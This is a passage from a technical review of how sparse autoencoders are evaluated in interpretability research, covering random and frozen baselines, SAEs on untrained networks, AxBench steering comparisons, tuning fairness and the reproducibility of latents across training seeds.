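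Korznikov and colleagues argue that soft-frozen latents are very unlikely to align with meaningful features. They calculate that the probability of a given feature having a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with any starting direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵. But a latent can be useful at a lower similarity. At 0.6 it already carries a large part of f, and other latents can help cancel the unwanted part along r.

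The probing and RAVEL scores stayed fairly stable under stricter limits. The table adds the paper's results for fully frozen and fully trained decoders. All the SAEs are BatchTopK SAEs for the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, with uniformly random starting directions.

| Minimum similarity to start | Highest possible similarity to f | Variance explained | Probing, 1 latent | RAVEL disentangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
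| None (fully trained) | 1.00 | 85.2% | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 78.5% | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 73.4% | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 69.1% | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1.00 (fully frozen) | 0.00 | 43.0% | 0.669 | 0.562 |

Variance explained and RAVEL scores fall most sharply between the last two rows, when the directions become completely fixed. Even a limit of 0.95 allows a direction to reach a similarity of 0.31 to f, about 15 times the chance level. The soft-frozen decoder is therefore good for studying how far directions need to move, but it is a poor null baseline.

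Chanin's shuffled dictionary showed that probing and auto-interpretability scores depend on when latents fire, not on their directions. The encoder can still learn when the decoder is frozen, so freezing the encoder gives a better baseline for these two measures. RAVEL depends on both the encoder and the decoder, so freezing either one gives an informative baseline.

The fully frozen baselines compare with the trained SAE as follows.

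| Measure | Fully trained | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 85.2% | 57.0% | 47.5% |
| Probing, 1 latent | 0.721 | 0.692 | 0.638 |
| Probing, 5 latents | 0.849 | 0.797 | 0.731 |
| RAVEL disentangle | 0.720 | 0.554 | 0.641 |

This frozen decoder scored higher than the one in the previous table because Korznikov and colleagues drew its random directions to match the covariance of real activations. These directions therefore contain some information about the model, even though training never adjusts them.

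The scores are easier to interpret when compared with a no-skill baseline. For probing, this baseline is 0.5. With one latent, the trained SAE scores 0.221 above it and the frozen encoder scores 0.138 above it, or 62% of the trained SAE's gain. For RAVEL, an edit that changed nothing would score 0 on cause and 1 on isolation, which also averages to 0.5 if the SAE's reconstruction does no damage. The frozen decoder achieves only a quarter of the trained SAE's gain over that baseline.

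Auto-interpretability scores also differ between the trained SAE and the frozen encoder. The trained SAE averaged 0.90 on a test where guessing would give 0.5, whereas only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents scored above 0.7.

The headline result also comes from the layer where the probing scores were closest. With one latent, the trained SAEs led the best fully frozen baseline at that layer by 0.002 or 0.029, depending on the SAE design. The lead was 0.076 or 0.086 at a later layer of Gemma-2-2B, and 0.053 or 0.113 in Llama-3-8B. RAVEL scores for trained and frozen SAEs were close at that later Gemma layer and in Llama, but they all fell between 0.48 and 0.53, which is about what an edit that changes nothing would score. The close match is therefore weak evidence about what the trained SAEs learned.

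Korznikov and colleagues ran significance tests on one-latent probing and RAVEL, with three training seeds for each SAE. The trained SAEs were significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons, which included soft-frozen versions, so it is too strong to say that random baselines match trained SAEs. But a dictionary of random directions can reach a probing score of 0.69, so that score alone is not evidence that an SAE has learned good directions. Random directions can score this well because, among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with almost any concept.

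Korznikov and colleagues also planted 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 present at a time. Two SAE designs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% and 9% of the features, almost all of them common. The test was demanding because, with 20 random directions present in 100 dimensions, a readout for an absent feature typically picks up interference of √(20/100), or about 45% of a feature's usual strength. Even so, a TopK SAE recovered the features much better than these two designs.

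*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* narrowed its conclusion over time, and the narrower conclusion fits the evidence better. In February 2026, the paper said that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The abstract listed by the ICML 2026 conference concludes only that current metrics cannot certify that SAEs have learned meaningful features. The revised paper describes the findings as a critique of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

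They recommend training all three baselines on the same data as any new SAE design and interpreting the gaps separately for each metric. Each baseline took about 12 hours to train on one GPU, which is a modest amount of compute for a paper that proposes a new design.

### SAEs for untrained networks

Researchers can also train the SAE as usual, but on a network with random weights instead of learned ones. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model, they used the trained version, the untrained version, and versions whose weights they replaced with random numbers of the same average size and spread.

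One study compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for trained and random networks by scoring 100 latents from each SAE with a test called fuzzing. In this test, a language model reads a description of a latent and some texts with certain tokens marked, then judges whether the latent fires on the marked tokens. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. The difference was clearer in small models such as Pythia-70M, and an earlier Anthropic study had also found a clear difference in a one-layer model.

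As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced each token's input vector with fresh random noise every time the token appeared, and scores fell almost to chance. The random networks must therefore have scored well because their activations still contained some structure from the text.

A short calculation shows how that structure can survive. Suppose the input to a layer is x = Dz, where z is a sparse list of the properties present and the columns of D are their directions. If the layer multiplies its input by a random table of weights W, its output is

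Wx = (WD)z.

The list z is the same as before, and only the directions have changed. An SAE could still recover the properties, even though the layer has learned nothing. Real layers are more complicated, but in toy experiments by Heap and colleagues, small random networks seemed to preserve sparse structure or even increase it.

An SAE that finds understandable latents in a random network may be describing that network correctly. The null result means only that a high auto-interpretability score doesn't show that the latents reflect anything the network *learned*.

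Other interpretability researchers accepted the results but attributed part of the similarity to the auto-interpretability pipeline. SAEs for random networks have many latents that fire on a single token. These are the easiest to describe, because "fires on the word *file*" predicts their activity almost perfectly. A latent for sarcasm would be more interesting but probably score lower.

Measurements by Heap and colleagues support this reply. For each latent, they calculated the entropy of its activity across tokens, which is zero if the latent fires on only one token and rises as its activity spreads over more. In trained networks, entropy increased in later layers, as one would expect if the latents there represented more abstract properties. In random networks, it was generally lower and did not rise in later layers in the same way. The SAEs for trained networks had evidently found something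 different, but the average auto-interpretability score did not reflect the difference. Heap and colleagues therefore do not claim that SAEs learn nothing extra from trained networks. They recommend routinely comparing with random networks and measuring how abstract the latents are.

### When the null test is at fault

Null tests can also make a sound method look broken, as an older dispute about saliency maps shows. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affected a classifier's answer. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that a map can help people debug a model only if the map depends on what the model has learned. For the model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, a map based on gradients is (w₁, w₂), so any change to the weights changes the map.

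Researchers tested saliency maps by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, either one layer at a time or cumulatively, and comparing the maps before and after. In another test, they compared maps from a normal network with maps from one trained on shuffled labels. In both tests, a map that stays much the same is a bad sign. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), guided backpropagation, which alters the gradients as it traces them back through the network, was among the methods that did badly. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods that leave the gradients unaltered did respond to random weights.

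*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) showed that the result of comparing saliency maps from trained and random networks depends on the task. If a picture contains one object on a plain background, a good map for a trained network should highlight the object. The map for a random network may highlight it as well, because all the edges are there. The two maps then look alike even if the method is sensitive to the weights, so their similarity is not enough to conclude that guided backpropagation ignores what the network has learned.

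Yona and Greenfeld therefore built images with more than one object, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another the shape. A sound method should highlight different objects for the two networks. Guided backpropagation did so, and its maps also differed visibly from those for a random network. Ordinary backpropagation passed too, so these checks gave no reason to prefer either method. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) concludes that failing the original check does not show that a method is generally insensitive to a model's weights.

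Passing the original check also proves little. A program that drew a new random pattern each time would pass because its maps would always change, but it would fail on the images with several objects. A program that traced edges would also fail on those images, because it would highlight every object regardless of what the network had learned to name.

Researchers could make null tests for SAEs stricter in the same way, by choosing concepts that can't be identified from a single token. For example, they could test whether a latent distinguishes "bank" as the side of a river from "bank" as a lender. A latent that fires on every "bank" would fail, even if it is easy to describe.

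## Selecting, labelling and tuning features for a fair comparison

A comparison with strong baselines is still unfair if the researchers set up one of the methods badly. To steer a model with an SAE, they have to choose a dictionary, a latent and a steering strength, and a poor choice of any of these can make the SAE look useless. Researchers disagree about how much such choices explain the poor results of SAEs on AxBench, a large steering benchmark.

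### How AxBench scored steering

In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared a dozen ways of making a language model bring up a chosen concept. They used instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B and intervened at two layers of each. For every layer, they sampled 500 concepts from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes descriptions of SAE latents, most of them written by language models. Some descriptions are specific, such as "References to rental services and associated equipment", and some are vague, such as "Statements about the nature and condition of entities".

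To steer with an SAE, they took the latent that came with the description and added its dictionary direction d to the activation x:

x + α·d, where α = steering factor × the latent's highest known activation

The model then responded to ordinary instructions, and another language model judged each response. It gave 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (c), for relevance to the instruction (i) and for fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

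score = 3 ÷ (1/c + 1/i + 1/f), or 0 if any of them is 0

A single low score pulls the harmonic mean down sharply. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) gives examples from a later experiment with the same scoring. When asked how to say "good evening" in French, a model steered towards alcohol answered "Bonsoir" and then advised the user to drink responsibly. It got 2 for the concept, 2 for relevance and 1 for fluency, which gives a harmonic mean of 3/(0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. When asked for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, a model steered towards China recommended sights in Beijing. It got 2 for the concept, 0 for relevance and 1 for fluency, so its harmonic mean is 0, although the ordinary mean would be 1.

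On AxBench, a response scores zero overall if it scores zero on any criterion, and at least 1 otherwise. SAEs averaged 0.165, so at least 83% of their responses must have scored zero on at least one criterion.

Steering strength matters because steering too weakly leaves the concept out of the answer, and steering too strongly ruins the answer. Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering factors for each concept, chose the best factor on five instructions, and reported its score on five others. Using separate instructions was important because the highest of 14 scores is likely to be high partly by chance. If every response scored either 0 or 1, the true average were 0.165 at every strength, and results at different strengths were independent, the best of 14 strengths would still average about 0.48 on the five instructions used to choose it.

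The table gives the average scores of the main methods, out of a possible 2.

| Method | How it steers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds an instruction, written by a language model, to mention the concept | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Finetunes a small edit to the activations | 0.741 |
| LoRA | Finetunes a small set of added weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Learns one direction for both detecting and steering | 0.543 |
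| Difference in means | Adds the average activation with the concept minus the average without it | 0.239 |
| SAE | Adds the direction of the latent with the matching description | 0.165 |
| SAE-A | Adds the direction of the latent that best detects the concept in labelled examples | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | Adds the direction that a probe learned | 0.098 |

SAE-A provides a check on the descriptions. Wu and colleagues generated 144 training examples for each concept, half of which contained the concept, and used them to select a latent. This raised the average AUROC for detecting concepts from 0.695 to 0.917, so another latent often detected the described concept much better than the one Neuronpedia matched to it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that Neuronpedia's descriptions tend to focus on single tokens and miss abstract concepts, and that this partly explains the SAEs' poor results. But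 selecting latents that were better at detecting concepts did not improve steering.

### Latents that detect and latents that steer

One explanation, from Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, is that some latents mainly track the input, while others mainly change the output. One latent in an early layer fired on the word "primary". Steering with it had no visible effect at moderate strengths, and at high strength the model repeated "school", as if continuing "primary school". Steering with a latent for hair in a later layer worked much better, and the model wrote about "a girl in the crowd, her hair a mess".

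People usually choose latents by reading the texts that activate them, which reveals little about what the latents do to the output. Arad and colleagues therefore proposed an output score:

1. Use the logit lens to list the 20 tokens that the latent's direction seems to promote most.
2. Give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", and amplify the latent strongly.
3. Find which of the 20 tokens now ranks highest in the model's predictions, and calculate (1 − r/V) × p, where r is its rank, p its probability and V the number of tokens in the vocabulary.
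4. Subtract the same quantity for the model without steering.

If V is 250,000 and "hair" ranks first with a probability of 0.8, step 3 gives almost exactly 0.8. The rank factor reduces the result by only 0.4% even for a token ranked 1,000th, so the output score mostly measures how likely the model becomes to produce one of the expected tokens. The latent for hair scored 0.808 and the one for "primary" scored 0.000005. Calculating the score takes about six seconds per latent on one GPU and needs no labelled examples.

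In both Gemma models, latents in early layers tended to track the input, those in late layers tended to change the output, and few did both. When Arad and colleagues kept only latents with an output score of at least 0.9, the average number of expected tokens per generated text rose from 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. Removing the same number of latents at random gave no significant improvement. However, the test is partly circular, because the expected tokens are the same 20 tokens that the output score uses.

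Other evidence suggests that a latent's activity is a poor guide to the effect of steering with it. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) selected latents whose activity was most strongly associated with a model's answers, then steered slightly along their directions. The associations were about a hundred times as large as the measured effects of steering.

Arad and colleagues also used AxBench, where a judge looks for the concept itself. Their results for Gemma-2-9B appear below with the original scores.

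| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, original AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, original result | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, original result | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, original result | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a nearly threefold improvement over AxBench's SAE results, but filtering latents accounts for only part of it. Their strictest filter raised the score to 1.9 times that of their own unfiltered rerun at layer 20 and 1.2 times at layer 31. At layer 31, three quarters of the total gain was already present in the unfiltered rerun.

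Arad and colleagues suggest that the rerun scored higher because it sampled different instructions or because the judge was unstable. They also used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge instead of GPT-4o-mini, and averaged in a different order. AxBench calculates a harmonic mean for each response and then averages these scores. Arad and colleagues averaged each criterion over five responses and then took the harmonic mean, which can never give a lower result. For example, if one response gets 2 for the concept, 0 for relevance and 2 for fluency, and another gets 0, 2 and 2, both score 0 on AxBench. Averaging each criterion first gives 1, 1 and 2, and a harmonic mean of 1.2, although neither response combines the concept with a relevant answer.

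Arad and colleagues copied the other methods' scores from AxBench, so those scores don't reflect the changes that raised the unfiltered SAE's score. The same changes might have raised them too, so the table doesn't establish that filtered SAEs beat ReFT-r1 at layer 31. The comparison between filtered and unfiltered SAEs is more reliable, because Arad and colleagues scored both with the same judge and averaging.

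A filter also changes which concepts count. AxBench tests one latent for each concept, so discarding a latent removes its concept from the average instead of finding a better latent for it. Suppose that 100 of 500 latents score 0.8 and the others score 0.1. The average is 0.24, and a filter that keeps only the 100 best latents raises it to 0.8. But those latents can steer towards only 100 of the 500 concepts. If the other 400 count as zero, the average over all 500 is 0.16. Arad and colleagues don't report how many of AxBench's concepts remained after filtering.

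*From Input to Output* (2026) measured this trade-off on 500 AxBench concepts, using layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B. It plotted the average score against coverage, the share of latents kept, and compared filters by the area under the curve. Its own filter, which uses descriptions of both what activates a latent and what the latent does to the output, had an area 30.5% larger than the output score's and 23.2% larger than the area with no filter. The output score's area was therefore about 94% of the area with no filter (1.232/1.305). This comparison covers only one layer of a smaller model and comes from a paper promoting a rival filter, but it suggests that the output score's success on Gemma-2-9B may not carry over to other models.

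### Relabelling latents from forum posts

Jørgensen and Hansen also replaced the descriptions. They collected posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to physics, where users attach tags such as "baseball" to their posts. They then looked for latents that fired often on posts with a given tag and rarely on other posts.

Their procedure treats each latent as a simple classifier, which assigns a tag to a post if the latent fires on more than a certain share of the post's tokens. They scored every pair of latent and tag with a version of F1:

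F1 = 2·TP ÷ (2·TP + w·FP + FN)

TP is the number of posts that the latent correctly flags, FP the number it wrongly flags and FN the number it misses. Ordinary F1 sets w, the weight on FP, to 1. Jørgensen and Hansen adjusted w for how common each tag is to make scores for rare and common tags comparable, and they chose a setting that penalizes false positives heavily. For a tag on 1% of posts, w is about 10.1. Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts have the tag, and a latent flags 50 of them and 10 other posts. Its ordinary F1 is 100/(100 + 10 + 50) = 0.63, but its adjusted score is 100/(100 + 101 + 50) = 0.40.

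The researchers excluded tags with too few posts, removed latents with an output score below 0.001 and kept the 50 best pairs. For each pair, they generated 20 responses at each of 20 steering strengths. They then repeatedly chose the best strength using 15 of the responses at each strength and tested it on the other five.

On several forums, the selected latents scored close to AxBench's LoRA result and far above its SAE result. They still scored below prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen think prompting is hard to beat because developers train these models to follow prompts, and they describe steering with latents as controlled damage to the model. They think steering is mainly useful in research, where its success is evidence that a latent's label is correct.

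### How much the relabelling proves

The experiment shows that some SAE latents steer much better than AxBench's average suggests. It doesn't identify a single cause, because Jørgensen and Hansen changed many things at once.

| Choice | AxBench | Jørgensen and Hansen |
|---|---|---|
| Source of labels | Descriptions written by language models | Tags chosen by forum users |
| Latents tested | 500 sampled from each list | The 50 best matches |
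| Layers of Gemma-2-9B | 20 and 31 | 17 and 32 |
| Sparsity | Higher L0 | L0 of about 10 |
| Intervention | Adds the latent's direction | Fixes the latent's value |
| Responses used to choose a strength | 5 | 15 |

Jørgensen and Hansen's experiment and AxBench both tuned the strength for each latent. Wu and colleagues state that in AxBench they selected the factor "independently for every concept" and multiplied it by each latent's own highest activation. One of Jørgensen and Hansen's explanations, that AxBench used one strength for all latents, therefore appears to be wrong.

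AxBench's choices of strength were less reliable, however, because they were based on fewer responses. Suppose that 40% of responses succeed at one strength and 20% at another. Comparing five responses at each strength would identify the better strength 75% of the time, counting ties as coin tosses, while comparing 15 would do so 89% of the time. This difference in reliability could explain a small part of the improvement.

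This probably doesn't explain most of the difference, because Jørgensen and Hansen also tested 100 random latents with their Neuronpedia descriptions and got results close to AxBench's. The type of intervention is also unlikely to explain it, since Wu and colleagues found that fixing a latent's value scored lower on average than adding its direction (0.088 versus 0.165).

In further tests, using SAEs with a higher L0 made little difference, and removing the output score from the procedure lowered results only modestly. Latents the procedure selected also did better than random latents when both kept their Neuronpedia descriptions, so selection helped even without the new labels.

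But the new labels also made the task easier. Prompting also scored higher with them, perhaps because "baseball" is a clearer target than "Scientific terms related to research findings and their implications". Jørgensen and Hansen reply that easier labels cannot be the whole explanation, since the gap in concept scores between prompting and SAEs nearly closed. That is some evidence that the new labels match their latents better. However, easy concepts could also narrow the gap if prompting was already too close to the maximum score to improve much.

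The easier labels weaken the comparison with LoRA in particular. Jørgensen and Hansen reused LoRA's score from AxBench, which was for steering towards the old concepts, and did not train LoRA on the new ones. Since prompting improved, LoRA might have too, so matching its old score is weak evidence that SAEs steer as well as LoRA.

The tags also gave the SAE labelled data, which removes one of its usual advantages, that it doesn't need labels. Anyone with some posts about baseball and some other posts can calculate a difference in means without training an SAE. Difference in means beat SAEs on AxBench, so the comparison needs it as a baseline on the same tags and posts.

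The results are also limited to favourable cases. The SAEs have about 131,000 latents, and the matches from the 11 forums cover at most 550 of them, or about 0.4%. The results can refute a claim that SAE latents cannot steer, but they do not show that an SAE contains a useful latent for most concepts. The method also failed to steer Llama-3.1-8B well with another group's SAEs.

Jørgensen and Hansen tuned their procedure on layer 32 and seven of the forums, without using layer 17 or the other four forums. Their good results at layer 17 are therefore unlikely to come from tuning the procedure until it worked there, which is a common problem.

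The judge may have scored some good latents too low. Steering towards "training" made a model fill a drawing of a house with the word "hypertrophy", which means muscle growth, and steering towards "Spain" made it write a code comment in Spanish. The judge gave both responses 0 for the concept. A latent with a consistent effect can still fail if its label names a slightly different concept. In a small trial, students scored somewhat more generously than the judge, but there was no clear evidence that the judge favoured particular methods.

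A fairer comparison would test every method with the same concepts, labelled examples, judge and instructions. It would report results for all concepts as well as for those that pass a filter. For now, AxBench still supports its narrower conclusion that picking a latent by its Neuronpedia description is a poor way to steer. Prompting remains the best method in both experiments.

### A reversal on the indirect-object task

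A weak first result also improved in a test based on indirect object identification (IOI), the task of choosing "Mary" over "John". *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compared SAEs with a supervised dictionary, which was built from knowledge of the task. Its direction for "Mary", for example, is the average activation on prompts where "Mary" is the right answer, minus the average over all prompts. Subtracting this direction and adding the one for "Mike" should make the model answer "Mike". To make the same change with an SAE, the researchers swapped a few latents. The SAEs had understandable latents for the task but controlled the model less well than the supervised dictionary.

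The SAEs in that comparison had not been tuned to perform as well as possible. In *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task*, Makelov (2024) trained SAEs with several sparsity penalties at each location in the model, saved them at different points in training, and for each location kept the SAE whose edits came closest to the activations for the changed prompt. These SAEs performed about as well as the supervised dictionary.

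Besides changing how features were selected, Makelov improved the training and tested newer designs, including TopK SAEs, which did especially well. The published version of the original paper, *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025), accordingly reports that recent designs are competitive with supervised features.

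This reversal is more convincing than the one on AxBench in one respect, because the task and the supervised method stayed the same. But it covers a narrower case, because the successful SAEs were trained only on IOI prompts and Makelov's selection rule required knowing what the activations should look like after a correct edit. A user who wants to steer a chatbot towards an unfamiliar concept usually has neither an SAE trained for that task nor known target activations. Choosing latents by how close they brought the activations to the target also worked better than choosing them by how well they matched a name, which fits the distinction Arad and colleagues draw.

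It is unclear whether the same pattern holds for unlearning, which means removing knowledge or a concept from a model. Jørgensen and Hansen describe unlearning as the negative side of steering, but AxBench and both replies tested only whether a method could add a concept. Better selection might also improve the disappointing unlearning results that Google DeepMind's team cited in 2025, though the best latents for removing a concept could differ from the best ones for adding it. A method that suppresses a topic may need to detect when the topic comes up, as input-tracking latents do. A fair unlearning comparison would therefore need its own search for latents and strengths, and would have to measure damage to unrelated knowledge.

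### Equal tuning effort

Researchers can give each method the same resources for choosing its settings, including labelled examples, scored responses and, where training is involved, compute. They can't give each method the same number of settings, because the methods have different kinds of settings, such as wording for a prompt and steering strength for an SAE. AxBench chose an SAE's steering strength by scoring 70 responses per concept, from 14 strengths on five instructions each. With the same number of scored responses, it could have tried 14 prompts on five instructions each. It tried only one prompt per concept, and prompting still outperformed SAEs, so unequal tuning of this kind cannot explain prompting's lead.

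The comparison with trained methods is less even. For the linear probe on Gemma-2-2B, Wu and colleagues list three batch sizes, four learning rates, four weight decay strengths and four training lengths, which give 192 possible combinations. They used ready-made SAEs and did not search over sparsity or dictionary size. However, they tuned the probe for detecting concepts because they lacked the compute to tune every method for steering. The probe was among the best methods at detection and among the worst at steering, so a large search doesn't help much if it optimises for a task other than the one being tested.

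The best setting can depend on the metric. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) compared several ways of setting the steering strength. Scaling it to the typical size of the activations gave the highest average judge score, but a fixed strength often produced more responses with very high scores. Researchers should therefore choose the metric before tuning and use it for every method.

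A reader can judge whether the effort was equal if the write-up gives the following details for each method:

- **The search:** every setting tried, including those that failed, and the number of responses scored at each.
- **The selection rule:** the metric and the examples used to choose settings, and whether any of them reappear in the final test. The ten concepts that Wu and colleagues used for tuning overlapped with their 500 test concepts.
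- **The labels:** who or what wrote them, and which methods could learn from them.
- **The coverage:** how many concepts or latents the researchers started with, and how many remained after each filter.
- **The origin of each score:** whether the researchers ran the method themselves or copied its result from a paper with other concepts or another judge.
- **The score before tuning:** the result with default settings, which shows how much of a method's lead comes from the search.

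## Choosing the number of random seeds

Two runs with identical settings can give different scores. In the customer-service example, five dictionaries trained the same way each classified between 960 and 975 messages correctly. Researchers therefore have to decide how many times to repeat an experiment and which part to repeat.

### Repeating the training or the test

An evaluation seed fixes the random choices in a test, such as which texts a probe learns from or which latents a language model describes. A training seed fixes the random choices in training the dictionary, which include the starting weights and sometimes the data. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) used one seed for both the starting weights and the data samples. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025)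 changed only the starting weights and gave every SAE the same data in the same order. This isolates the effect of the starting weights, but it may understate how much two independently trained dictionaries differ.

Suppose that a score has a standard deviation of σₜ = 0.02 across training seeds and σₑ = 0.01 across evaluation seeds. If researchers train R dictionaries and score each one E times, the average has a standard deviation of

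√(σₜ²/R + σₑ²/(R × E)).

Scoring one dictionary once gives a standard error of 0.022, and scoring it 100 times lowers this only to 0.020. Training five dictionaries and scoring each once gives 0.010. Extra evaluation seeds reduce only the noise from evaluation, not the variation between training runs, because every rescoring uses the same dictionary.

The first term can be large. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) tested interventions with 15 SAEs on a model that processes images of the sky. All 15 SAEs did better than a random direction, but only two did better than difference in means. SAEs that differed only in their seed scored up to 18.4 percentage points apart, so a study with one SAE could have reported that SAEs do better or worse than difference in means.

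Using the same seed for every SAE could make their latents match more closely than they otherwise would. Google DeepMind's team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, which may explain some of the good matches another group had found between Gemma Scope latents in neighbouring layers.

### Do dictionaries recur?

Latents have no natural order, so comparing two dictionaries requires pairing their latents. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. By this rule, two SAEs for Llama 3 8B with about 131,000 latents each shared 30% of their latents, and two for Pythia-160M with 32,768 latents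 each shared 42%.

With nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in each had no matching latent in any of the other eight. Some of these had accurate descriptions, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single run therefore misses latents that people could understand. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations, but not a complete list of the features a model uses.

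Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, thought this too pessimistic. They proposed PW-MCC, the average similarity of matched directions (MCC) between two trained dictionaries. TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents for Pythia-160M scored about 0.80. Common latents were more consistent than rare ones, with an average similarity of 0.96 in the most active group and 0.51 in the least active. Latents with similar directions also tended to have similar descriptions.

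A score of 0.80 is the average similarity across pairs of latents, not the share of latents that recur. With a threshold of 0.7, all pairs would pass if each had a similarity of 0.80, but only half would pass if half had 1.0 and half had 0.6. Song and colleagues also chose the settings for each design that gave the highest PW-MCC over three runs, so their reported scores are probably somewhat higher than new runs would give.

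Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, offer an explanation for much of the disagreement. They assume that activations are sums of a few features from a fixed set, and prove that under certain conditions a good dictionary of limited size recovers the most common features first. Larger dictionaries should then keep those features and add rarer ones. They tested this on two embedding models, which turn whole texts into vectors, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. They counted a latent as recurring if it could be paired with a latent in the other dictionary at a decoder similarity of at least 0.7. For one of the models, Gemini Embedding 2, they also ran a check with a second training seed.

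| Latents | Recur with another seed | Recur in every larger dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 (91.8%) | 303 (59.2%) |
| 4,096 | 3,564 (87.0%) | 2,974 (72.6%) |
| 32,768 | 17,856 (54.5%) | 15,881 (48.5%) |

The share of latents that recur with another seed falls as dictionaries grow, which agrees with Paulo and Belrose, but the number that recur rises from 470 to 17,856. A large dictionary can therefore have a low recurrence rate and still contain many reproducible latents, along with a long tail of unreliable ones.

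A latent can be reproducible without being a good match for one feature. In the smallest dictionary, almost 92% of latents recurred with another seed, but only 59% survived in every larger dictionary. Some of those that didn't survive may be mixtures of features, which small dictionaries learn reliably because they have too few latents to represent each feature separately. For example, Peng and colleagues report that one latent in the dictionary with 4,096 latents responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films, while the largest dictionary had separate latents for these.

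Peng and colleagues also trained SAEs on different text datasets. Between 26% and 59% of the SAEs' directions recurred across datasets, compared with at most 15% of principal components. This is good evidence that SAEs learn more than the peculiarities of one dataset. However, the study covers only embedding models, and the theory assumes that a fixed set of features exists, which could be wrong even though the theory's predictions held.

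A good dictionary can also have low consistency across runs, which can be mistaken for poor quality. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on artificial data with 80 planted features. The dictionaries matched the planted features with a score of 0.95 but matched each other with a score of 0.77. Because there were more latents than features, several latents could represent the same feature, and how latents were assigned to features varied between runs.

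### Which latents fail to recur

To measure how often each latent recurs, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, varying only the starting weights. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of the other SAEs. About 52% of latents recurred in at least 95% of the runs, while 10% recurred in at most 5%.

Those unstable latents were less important to the model's performance. The researchers removed four of them for every stable latent because the unstable ones fired less often, but removing the stable ones still did more damage. The important but unstable latents that Delisle and Tan traced to one dominant direction seem to be a rare exception.

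Individual unstable latents rarely recurred, but the unstable latents occupied much the same lower-dimensional region of activation space in every run, which suggests that the runs divided that region differently. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect in artificial data with 100 planted features. Latents for the 80 features with unrestricted directions recurred almost every time, but latents for the 20 features that shared a single plane recurred about 25% of the time.

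The design and settings of an SAE also affect its stability. In the GPT-2 experiments, raising the number of active latents from 32 to 80 lowered the share of stable latents from 62% to 50%. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a much sharper drop, from about 64% with 64 active latents to almost none with 256. In the same paper, six statistics from a single run predicted which latents were stable with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.61 for firing frequency alone. Such a predictor could help people who cannot do many runs, though building it requires training several SAEs.

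Researchers disagree about which designs are most stable. Gerasimov et al. and Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs, but Song et al. found the opposite. The L1 SAEs in Song et al. had many latents that rarely fired, which lowered the SAEs' average similarity.

Some of the instability may come from the SAE's encoder, which has to choose latents in a single step. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) replaced this step with a separate optimisation for each activation. Consistency between dictionaries was 17.6% higher than the average for six SAE designs, although comparing it with the best of the six would be a stricter test.

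### Thresholds, matching rules and chance

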